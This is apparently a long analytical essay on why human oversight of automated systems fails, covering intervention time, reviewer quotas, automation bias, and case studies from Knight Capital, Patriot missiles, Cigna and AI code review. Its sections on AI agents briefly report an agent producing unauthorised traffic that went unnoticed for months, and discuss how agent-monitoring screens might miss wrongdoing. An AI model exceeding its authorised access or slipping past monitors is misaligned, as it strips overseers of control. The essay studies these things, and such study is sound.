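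Checking against criteria is often the right way to review something, as when a form needs a signature, but there is a risk that reviewers will do nothing else. An office could test for this by planting mistakes of form and of substance in the cases they review. If Sarma is right, reviewers under heavy quotas will still catch missing dates but miss well-formatted refusals that rest on the wrong rule.

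Sarma's main thesis is much stronger. She argues that systems built by optimisation, in particular language models trained on human ratings of their answers, can never be governed by norms. On her account, a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as non-negotiable, and must have an alarm outside its own calculations that stops the process when such a boundary is at risk. Training compresses every value into one score, so if accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user can earn 101, the system will give up accuracy. She considers it formally impossible for such systems to be governed by norms, and holds that greater scale or more training cannot change this.

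The weakest point in Sarma's argument is her premise that maximising an objective determines everything an optimised system does. Maier and colleagues argue that trained models almost surely fail to satisfy their objective, however well someone specified it. A language model in ordinary use also computes probabilities for the next piece of text and picks from them without calculating its training score. Sarma acknowledges that humans look like products of optimisation too, but replies that evolution selected for fitness and left us with mechanisms that work by their own rules. A critic can say the same of training. Her proof therefore doesn't rule out a model with the alarm she describes, though this objection doesn't show that any model has one.

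Other objections concern how useful the thesis would be if it were true. Sarma accepts that engineers can add a filter that blocks certain outputs, and calls this external management of an instrument. But if the filter stops a claim from being refused, the claimant will not mind whether the alarm is inside the system or outside it. Sarma also concedes that no outside observer can establish that the alarm is present, even in a human being. She responds to the demand for evidence by saying that her argument is about what norm-following requires and is not empirical. This makes the argument hard to use for deciding whom or what to trust with a claim.

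Sarma attributes the decline of reviewers to the machine's inability to bear responsibility, which leaves the human to carry all of it. But the same decline could occur without a machine, in an office where junior clerks make recommendations from a paper rulebook. It takes only recommendations that are sometimes wrong and a manager who counts signatures.

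## What happens when a system acts faster than a person can respond?

The benefits office could give its reviewer more time by hiring more people. Hiring does not help when a system finishes its work before anyone could take in what it was doing, which was Wiener's worry about fast machines. His argument comes down to a condition on time. People can correct a system's action in time only if

detection + understanding + decision + action < intervention window.

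Detection lasts from the first sign of a wrong action until somebody notices it. Understanding then lasts until that person knows enough about the fault to tell which response would help. Decision covers choosing the response and getting any permission it needs. Action covers carrying out the response until the system has stopped or changed course.

A faster stop button shortens only the last stage of the response. Suppose the benefits office lets its software pay and refuse claims by itself, at the usual 75 an hour, and a bad update makes it apply last year's rules. Claimants' phone calls alert the staff after 60 minutes. The staff take another 90 minutes to find the cause, 30 to get a manager's agreement and 2 to shut the software down. By the time it stops, the software has decided about 227 claims under the wrong rules. A button that worked instantly would have prevented only two or three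 of those decisions.

Staff could respond much sooner by stopping the software before they understand the fault. This is often wise, but they need prior permission to act on a suspicion, and stopping must do less harm than carrying on. Unlike a benefits office, a missile battery under attack cannot pause for an afternoon.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. In 2012 it lost more than $460 million through a fault in its own router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets.

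Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003, but left the code in place. Two years later it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so on the missed server the flag started the old function, which could no longer detect when to stop.

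| Time | What the systems did | What the staff knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 to 9:30 | Sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" | Did not act on them, and generally did not review such messages |
| 9:30, market opens | The router began sending endless orders to fill 212 customer orders | Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account |
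| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks | Looked for the cause while trading went on, and removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg there too |
| About 10:15 | The orders stopped | Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion bought and $3.15 billion sold short |

The first sign of the fault was a series of emails that began 89 minutes before the market opened. They gave Knight a chance to fix the fault before it did any harm, but nobody had designed them as alerts. Once trading began, the router made about 1,500 trades a second. Nobody could have stopped a particular trade at that speed, but people could still have limited the total.

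Senior staff noticed the symptom almost at once, but understanding it took much longer because the account mixed positions from several sources, and the monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and was inaccurate when trading was heavy. The technology team attempted a repair before they had found the cause. They also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so Knight stayed connected while they searched. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. A quicker off switch would have saved only the time between deciding to stop and stopping. Knight later settled with the SEC (2013) for $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

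### The Patriot's human veto

People at Knight had 45 minutes to respond, far more than the crews of the Patriot, an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and shoots down those it classifies as threats. Raytheon, the manufacturer, describes the Patriot as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

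The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. A Patriot crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure its own crew did not know about. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

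The crew had a minute, which was enough time to decide whether to press a button but not to find out that the radar was wrong, because they had almost nothing to check it against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the British inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly. Waiting would probably also have saved the aircraft, since the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew that waits while a real missile approaches may be killed, and the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence.

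Commanders then kept the launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, to give people time for a second look before any shot. On 2 April the radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a second battery made the same mistake seconds after the first, which seemed to confirm the error. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that he meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The missile hit a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The officer had more time because the launchers were on standby, but he did not know, or had forgotten, that his order would lead to a launch.

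Despite these failures, the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory body to the American defence secretary, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But there were also some 41,000 coalition flights, and the board thought that a largely automatic protocol, which suits a heavy missile attack, was a poor match for such conditions. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

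*Machine Failing* argues that better operators alone would probably not have made much difference. The identification equipment performed so badly that even an experienced crew would have had very little time or information to overrule the system. The Air Force went further than the board and forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to request authorisation, so the rule effectively removed the Patriot from combat. Sending the decision to a slower authority makes a wrong shot less likely, but the defence may then come too late.

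### Taking back the wheel

The general who asked for a study of the shootings described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Drivers of automated cars face a milder version of this, which researchers have timed in detail.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 people in a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway at 70 miles an hour. The car occasionally asked them to take over, though there was no emergency. Those who had been watching the system took about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.5. Those who had been reading a newspaper took a median of about 6. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.5 seconds and about 800 metres in 26.

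A driver who has control of the car may not yet know what is going on around it. For *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their relative speeds. Participants placed the cars better as the clips got longer, up to 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgement of speed was still improving at 20 seconds. The two experiments tested different people on different tasks, so we cannot simply subtract one result from the other, but they suggest that a driver may be steering for ten seconds or more before knowing how fast the neighbouring cars are going. Steering showed a similar lag in *Transition to Manual* (2014), a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, in which drivers needed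 around 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position on the road.

Urgency makes people respond faster but less well. In *Take Over!* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of a hazard. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally responded worse. Measuring only the time until drivers first touched the wheel would therefore make the five-second group look like the better drivers.

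Drivers probably perform worse on the road than in these experiments. In the takeover studies the car announced the handover, which removed most of the detection stage, whereas a safety driver like the one in the 2018 Uber crash has to notice the fault unprompted. Volunteers in a simulator also expect something to happen before long. Hawley draws the same lesson from weapons and aircraft, where operators who have been out of the loop are slower to detect an abnormal situation and to take the right action.

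### When the system is an AI agent

Problems are harder to spot in an AI agent that can choose among many kinds of action than in Knight's router, which could do only one kind of thing, very fast. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Over a month, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. Someone approving each sale might have found little to object to, because the fault lay in the pattern of sales. The article concludes that the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act fit poorly with systems meant to run largely without people.

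Speed makes this worse. If agents in the benefits office worked on all 600 claims at once and finished in ten minutes, the last decision would go out before the reviewer could complete a single 12-minute review. The staff who needed 182 minutes to stop a bad update would stop it only after all the day's claims had been decided under the wrong rules.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) also treats people as being in control only if they can step in early enough to change the outcome. It distinguishes technical control, whether anyone could stop the system, from institutional control, whether anyone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. In the OpenAI agent incident that came to light in July 2026, engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.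 The paper calls for AI laboratories to publish the time they take to build a system alongside the time they take to check it. If building time keeps falling and checking time does not, the laboratory is losing the ability to intervene, whatever powers its safety staff hold.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose relying less on human reactions. They argue that legal rules have to operate at the moment an agent acts and at the agent's speed. In their design, a register links every agent to a legal person who is accountable for it, and software checks the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms while it runs. The architecture is a proposal, and they list empirical validation among its open questions.

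### Limits that people set beforehand

Their proposal is one example of a wider answer to the problem of speed, which is for people to do their thinking before the machine starts. Stock exchanges have worked this way for decades. Under a rule that applies for most of the trading day in the United States, computers halt trading for 15 minutes when they detect a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index. People chose that threshold in advance, so nobody has to understand the panic or debate whether to stop trading while it is happening. The pause then gives people time for the stages they cannot hurry.

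Some evidence from warfare supports this. A report by the American research organisation CNA (2018) argues that requiring a human in the loop for the decision to pull the trigger will not eliminate risks to civilians, since people in combat also misidentify what they see. For example, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. The report finds that moving some critical tasks to an earlier stage of targeting has been more successful, as it leaves fewer decisions to make under pressure.

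A cap on spending or exposure limits how much harm can accumulate before anyone responds. Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account where its unwanted positions built up on 1 August, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about the first second. American rules already required brokers to have controls that kept orders within preset credit and capital thresholds, and the SEC found that Knight had broken those rules.

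An organisation that knows how long its people take to respond can also work out how fast it may safely let a system run:

greatest safe speed = tolerable number of wrong actions ÷ response time.

If the benefits office could accept 45 claims decided under the wrong rules, and still needed about three hours to respond, its software should decide no more than 15 claims an hour, a fifth of its present speed. The office could instead keep the speed and lengthen the intervention window by holding every refusal letter and payment until the next day. Claimants would wait longer for their money, but staff who found a fault that afternoon could undo all of its effects. If an action is irreversible, such as a missile launch, delaying it is the only way to gain that extra time, and sometimes no extra time is available.

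A limit can catch a fault whose cause nobody foresaw, but its designers have to choose a quantity that the fault will change. Nobody at Knight expected Power Peg to come back, yet a $2 million limit would still have caught it if it had been connected. Knight also had a control that kept order prices within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that came in before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212 customer orders. Less than a year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks went on using test data after the market opened. The firm corrected that system but never asked broadly whether other systems might send erroneous orders.

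Rules made in advance can also cause harm. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile by following criteria that people had drawn up carefully in peacetime, and there was a minute left to correct the error. The criteria were broad, to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Ministry of Defence inquiry thought they should have been much tighter given the known threat from Iraq. Hawley calls such software "brittle" because it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. He adds that these situations, which call for skilled human intervention, are also the hardest to train people for.

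The benefits office could set its software to stop after 350 refusals in a day. That rule would catch an update that refused everybody, but it would miss one that refused the wrong 300 people, since the day's total would look normal. It would also miss the ordinary 30 mistakes a day, which somebody can find only by reading the files.

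## What happens when there are more decisions than a reviewer can consider?

The reviewer in the benefits office could spend an hour on any one claim, or leave it until tomorrow, but she cannot do that for all 600. She has 48 seconds for each. A full review takes 12 minutes, so reviewing every claim fully would take 120 hours of work a day, and the office would need fifteen reviewers.

She could refuse to hurry, but she would then finish 40 claims a day and leave 560 unsigned. No recommendation takes effect without her signature, so after a five-day week 2,800 claims would be waiting, or 70 working days of reading. A claimant who joined the end of that queue would wait fourteen weeks. By then the rent would be long overdue, and a claim that was not urgent when it arrived would have become urgent.

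Her other option is to read some files properly and sign the rest unread. Suppose a bare signature takes six seconds, or a tenth of a minute. If *N* claims arrive in a day and she fully reviews *x* of them, her 480 minutes go as follows:

12*x* + 0.1(*N* − *x*) = 480.

The table assumes that the software is wrong 5% of the time, that its mistakes fall evenly across the files, and that a full review always catches them.

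| Claims a day | Average time per claim | Full reviews she can fit in | Mistakes she finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 48 seconds | 35 | 1.8 of 30 |
| 1,200 | 24 seconds | 30 | 1.5 of 60 |
| 2,400 | 12 seconds | 20 | 1 of 120 |
| 4,800 | 6 seconds | 0 | 0 of 240 |

The reviewer's detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that she corrects, starts at about 6%. Doubling the number of claims more than halves it, to 2.5%, because signing the extra claims also takes time she would have spent reading. Choosing which claims to read by sampling or by risk could improve on these figures, but at 4,800 claims a day she has no time to read any.

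### What a hurried reviewer drops first

A reviewer who has 48 seconds for each claim will probably shorten her review of every file, and the checks she skips determine which mistakes she can no longer catch.

She has to sign, because the claim cannot proceed without her signature. Reading the evidence will probably be the first step she drops, since it takes up most of the 12 minutes and the office's records don't show whether she did it. She may still compare the recommendation with the summary on her screen, which takes seconds and will turn up a missing date or a name that doesn't match. But if the software ignored a letter from a hospital, she will find out only by opening the letter. So she may still catch clerical slips almost as well as before but stop catching errors of substance, as Sarma's account of hurried checkers would predict.

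Disagreeing also takes longer than agreeing. If the office asks her to write a justification for each override, and that takes four minutes, every override uses up the time for five other claims. A reviewer with a vague doubt about one file and 300 more to sign before she goes home has a good reason to let the doubt go.

### Ashby's law

The law of requisite variety, from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), holds that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to correct. In the simplest version, any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. A controller with *R* responses to *D* disturbances then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With ten kinds of fault and two responses, at least five outcomes remain possible, although the goal is presumably a single outcome.

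The law explains why a stop button is a poor way to correct individual claims. The button's owner can only press it or leave it alone, while a day can go wrong in a vast number of ways. The reviewer can sign or reverse each recommendation, which is either right or wrong. Over a day of 600 recommendations, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible patterns of right and wrong recommendations and 2⁶⁰⁰ possible patterns of response, so by this count she has enough variety.

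What she lacks is information about which response to use. Ashby connected his law to Claude Shannon's theory of communication, arguing that nothing can regulate better than its capacity to carry information allows. Shannon measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If each recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong, the uncertainty about any one of them is

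−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits.

With 600 recommendations a day, the reviewer starts with about 172 bits of uncertainty about which ones are right. Reading 40 files removes about 11.5 bits and leaves about 160. Her decisions on the other 560 files cannot depend on whether the software was right, because she has not read them.

Ashby's law can be satisfied without a person reading every claim. If all 30 mistakes came from one outdated table of rent limits, correcting the table would remove them, and the office would have had one disturbance to deal with instead of 30. Anyone who cites Ashby to show that a few people can never control a large system must therefore also show that its faults have little in common. The controller also need not be a person, since a software rule that blocks refusals when documents are missing supplies responses too. The law sets only a minimum, however,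 and a wide range of responses does not guarantee control. The reviewer who overrides at random has such a range and makes the results worse.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Two widely reported cases give a time per decision far below 48 seconds, though the two figures come from very different kinds of evidence.

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to compare the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company would accept it. If the claim's diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor signed the denial. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong (2023) reported that, according to internal documents they obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over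 two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that average, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. The average does not show how doctors divided that time among the claims. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors submitted denials in batches and that 50 took about ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each. The average would also be 1.2 seconds if doctors studied one claim in a hundred for two minutes and spent no time on the other 99.

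Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that used no artificial intelligence and helped the company pay doctors faster for routine procedures. It also said that the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

This reply is partly right, because confirming that two codes do not match takes very little time, and a patient who has already had a blood test cannot lose it. But the patient can still be billed for it. One patient in the report, himself a doctor, fought a $350 charge for a vitamin D test until an independent reviewer found that the test had been medically necessary. Nobody could have determined that from the codes without his medical history. The doctors' signatures added nothing to the software's decision unless the denials needed medical judgement, and 1.2 seconds was not enough time for that.

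### Lavender's 20 seconds

The second figure is based on memory. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza for *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. They described a system called Lavender that rated people by how likely they were to be militants, and that at one stage had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and handled dozens a day. According to the report, this check was mainly to make sure the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women among their fighters.

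Abraham's sources were anonymous, and nobody has published logs that would confirm the reported time or show how it varied between officers, targets and weeks of the war. The Israeli army disputed the account, saying it did not use an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

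If the officers' account is accurate, what they checked matters more than how long they took. They said that the army began to rely on the system after staff examined a sample of several hundred names and found it right about 90% of the time. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who shared a fighter's name or used a phone that once belonged to one. The officers kept the quickest check and dropped the one that required the underlying intelligence, as a hurried reviewer in the benefits office might.

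The number of targets does not seem to fully explain why the checks were so short. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes. Officers surely had other work, but a day with 60 targets has room for longer checks if commanders want them. The length of the checks also reflects a decision about how much checking a target deserved.

### Software that outgrows its reviewers

Software companies keep far better records of their reviewing than insurers or armies make public. A programmer usually proposes a change to a shared program by submitting a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before anyone merges it into the program, and each step is timestamped.

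*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens when AI multiplies these requests. It uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in ten months. The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of requests as written by AI.

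The number of requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of human reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Requests also became longer, with the median rising from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. He et al. also separated human reviews with written comments from silent approvals. Commented reviews fell from about 39% of requests to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half.

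For every 100 pull requests before the expansion, there were about 310 after it. The number that received a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, so reviewers do not appear to have become lazier. But silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled, and most of the additional requests received no human comment.

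Other results in the study support this reading. He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. The labelled requests also drew slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The queue for commented reviews never returned to its earlier speed, and overall waiting times fell in 2026 because a smaller share of requests joined that queue.

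This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its experience may not be typical of the industry. Public projects show a similar but more varied pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests that people and AI wrote together. It found that most closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little stake in the code got theirs approved faster than core members did.

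*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI code, and its results are less uniform. Humans consistently reviewed about 80% of requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. The rate fell steeply, to below 30%, for requests from contributors classed as operating fleets of agents. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so part of the difference comes from who these people are and how they already worked.

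### Do flat revert rates show that review still works?

If human review was catching serious faults, cutting it back should have let more of them through. Yet at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. The share of requests that people merged was nearly flat, slipping from 91% to 85%. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

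The merge rate says very little, because merging is the decision that review is supposed to inform. A reviewer who approves everything produces an excellent merge rate. Reverts are better evidence, since they come afterwards, but somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it. The revert rate is therefore a product of three things:

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of those that review misses × share of the missed faults that people later notice and revert.

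The revert rate can stay the same while the number of undetected faults doubles. Suppose 10 changes in 100 are faulty. If review catches 5 of them, and people later notice and revert 2 of the other 5, 3 faults remain in the program. If review catches only 2, and people who know the code less well notice and revert 2 of the other 8, 6 faults remain.

These numbers are invented, and there are more reassuring explanations. The AI reviewers may be catching the problems people used to catch. Human review may never have prevented many reverts, in which case the company lost little by doing less of it. The changes labelled as AI-written may also have been safer. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but say that their measures would miss slower damage, including undiscovered defects and code that was becoming harder to maintain.

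A second study, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), measures some of what reverts leave out. It followed individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects for up to a year after merging, and recorded whether each line was later changed or removed, and why. Lines written by AI agents and lines attributed to people were about equally likely to be replaced overall, but bug fixes replaced agent-written lines at a rate about 51% higher than human ones. By 180 days, bug fixes had changed or removed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human ones.

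Xia and Miller found no statistically significant difference in reverts alone. Their estimated revert rate was 42% higher for agent-written lines, but the uncertainty ranged from 43% lower to more than three times as high. Reverts alone would have given them no clear sign of the problem they found in the bug fixes. Developers often repair a faulty change without undoing it, so the revert rate can stay flat while repairs increase.

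Bug fixes, like reverts, depend on someone or something finding the bug, so the automatic scans in the same study are useful. The scanner applied the same rules to every change, whether or not anyone had complained about it, and flagged serious security weaknesses about 1.5 times as often per line in agent-written code as in human-written code. Some of those will be false alarms, and the people in the study may have used AI without leaving a trace, which would obscure the true difference.

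None of this shows that review would have caught the additional bugs. The closest evidence comes from Xia and Miller's comparison between projects. In projects where the share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, the replacement rate of agent-written lines, relative to that of human-written lines, was about 6% higher. This result is barely statistically significant, and the six project characteristics they tested together explain about 6% of the variation between projects. Teams that skip review may also be careless in other ways, which could account for the difference.

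Both studies can be right. He and colleagues looked for fixes by the same author within two weeks, at a single company whose code is mostly private, while Xia and Miller followed lines of code for months and counted repairs by anyone. The company's flat revert rate rules out a flood of obvious failures, but it doesn't show that the remaining reviews work. The rate would be much the same if reviewers had stopped finding subtler faults and nobody else had found them yet.

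Xia and Miller argue that human reviewers cannot indefinitely absorb the extra code that AI produces. Writing and reviewing code used to go at similar speeds because people did both, but AI has removed the limit of human speed from writing only. Xia and Miller expect the process to break down under the backlog unless the two speeds come under the same control again. They also argue that handing review to AI would remove the last point at which human understanding sets the pace. They did not test whether automated reviewers do the job worse than people.

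### Thirty thousand agents

Figures from the AI company Anthropic show how far decisions can outnumber the people available to review them. According to The Decoder, human code review had already become a bottleneck there. In September 2026 the company disclosed that, at any one time in August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that these agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Spending one second on each decision would have occupied about 1,650 people full time.

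Anthropic has software screen every action before it takes effect. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the software blocked about one in 47,000 decisions, or about 21,000 over the month. A second system examines transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. According to Mint, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious to humans.

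The figures measure scale and don't show that Anthropic has lost control of its agents. Most of a billion decisions may be as harmless as opening a file, and on Ashby's account a controller can be partly made of software. Fifty cases a week is also few enough for people to study each one closely. That gives them control only if the 50 are the right ones, and the low block rate can't settle this. The rate could be low because the agents rarely do anything wrong, or because the screen rarely recognises it when they do.

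## How well do people catch a system's mistakes when they have the time?

Suppose the benefits office hires fourteen more reviewers, so that each of the day's 600 claims gets a full 12-minute review. Experiments with people who check machines suggest that the reviewers would still correct far fewer than all 30 mistakes, although the calculations so far have assumed that a full review always finds a mistake. Even with plenty of time, a reviewer may trust the recommendation over the evidence, lose concentration during long periods of checking, overlook mistakes because they are rare, or no longer know how to decide a claim without help.

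### Trusting the recommendation

A reviewer with automation bias may accept the system's wrong recommendations or miss problems it does not flag. In both cases, she relies on its output instead of searching for herself. When she does search, the output can affect what she looks for. If the system recommends refusing a claim because the claimant earns too much, she will check the payslips for high earnings, and may stop at a month with overtime before she reaches the letter showing that the job has ended.

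Psychologists first described the bias in aviation. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time, even though they had the information to catch the system's mistake. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the clearest medical estimate comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

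| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the fifteen reviewers resisted wrong recommendations as well as the very experienced radiologists did, they would correct about 14 of the 30. Reviewers who did no better than the inexperienced radiologists would correct 6. The comparison is rough, since rating an image on a scale differs from answering yes or no, but it shows how much a wrong suggestion can lower the accuracy of people who do the job well without one.

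Experts can also trust a machine too little. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists checked heart scans for severe narrowing of the aortic valve, with and without AI guidance. None consistently accepted the AI's advice. Those who accepted more of it generally improved more, and only two improved significantly. A hospital that responded to the mammogram results by telling its doctors to distrust their software would therefore lose some of the software's benefit.

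### A system that fails while people watch

The radiologists' system made occasional mistakes. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice a system breaking down. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents, who still worked under supervision. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. Participants were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

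The experimenters had edited the AI's recommendations so that they were right 90% of the time over the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and wrong every time in the last ten. During those last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to listen and answer first, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this second approach "cognitive forcing". They hope that people who have already reached a view will use the advice to test it, instead of starting from the advice.

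The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Forming a view before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, those who had done so were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who had seen the recommendation first. Half of the recordings were abnormal, so tossing a coin would have given 50%. These results do not establish that forming a view first does harm. Each group had 24 people, who differed widely, and by a rough calculation from the published figures, the gap in the last block is less than twice its standard error.

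Tiredness probably does not explain the overall decline, although the blocks always came in the same order. When participants answered before seeing the recommendation, their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. After seeing the AI's advice, they changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had heard that the AI was 96% accurate doubted themselves when they disagreed with it. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell before their trust in the AI did.

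Only six of the 48 participants reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each correct answer was an override. Participants therefore caught 58% of the mistakes in that block, but most of them did not put these together and realise that the system was failing.

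Someone looking at all the participants' answers together could easily have seen the failure. The accuracy figures for the first block imply that participants overrode between 9% and 29% of the system's recommendations, and by the last block they were overriding 58%. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases together, may be better placed to spot a malfunction than a doctor treating one patient.

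### Warned about discrimination

Reviewers might do better if they were told in advance what was wrong with the system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times.

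The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used those results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality. Some deciders had no AI, while the rest had one of the two and knew which. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

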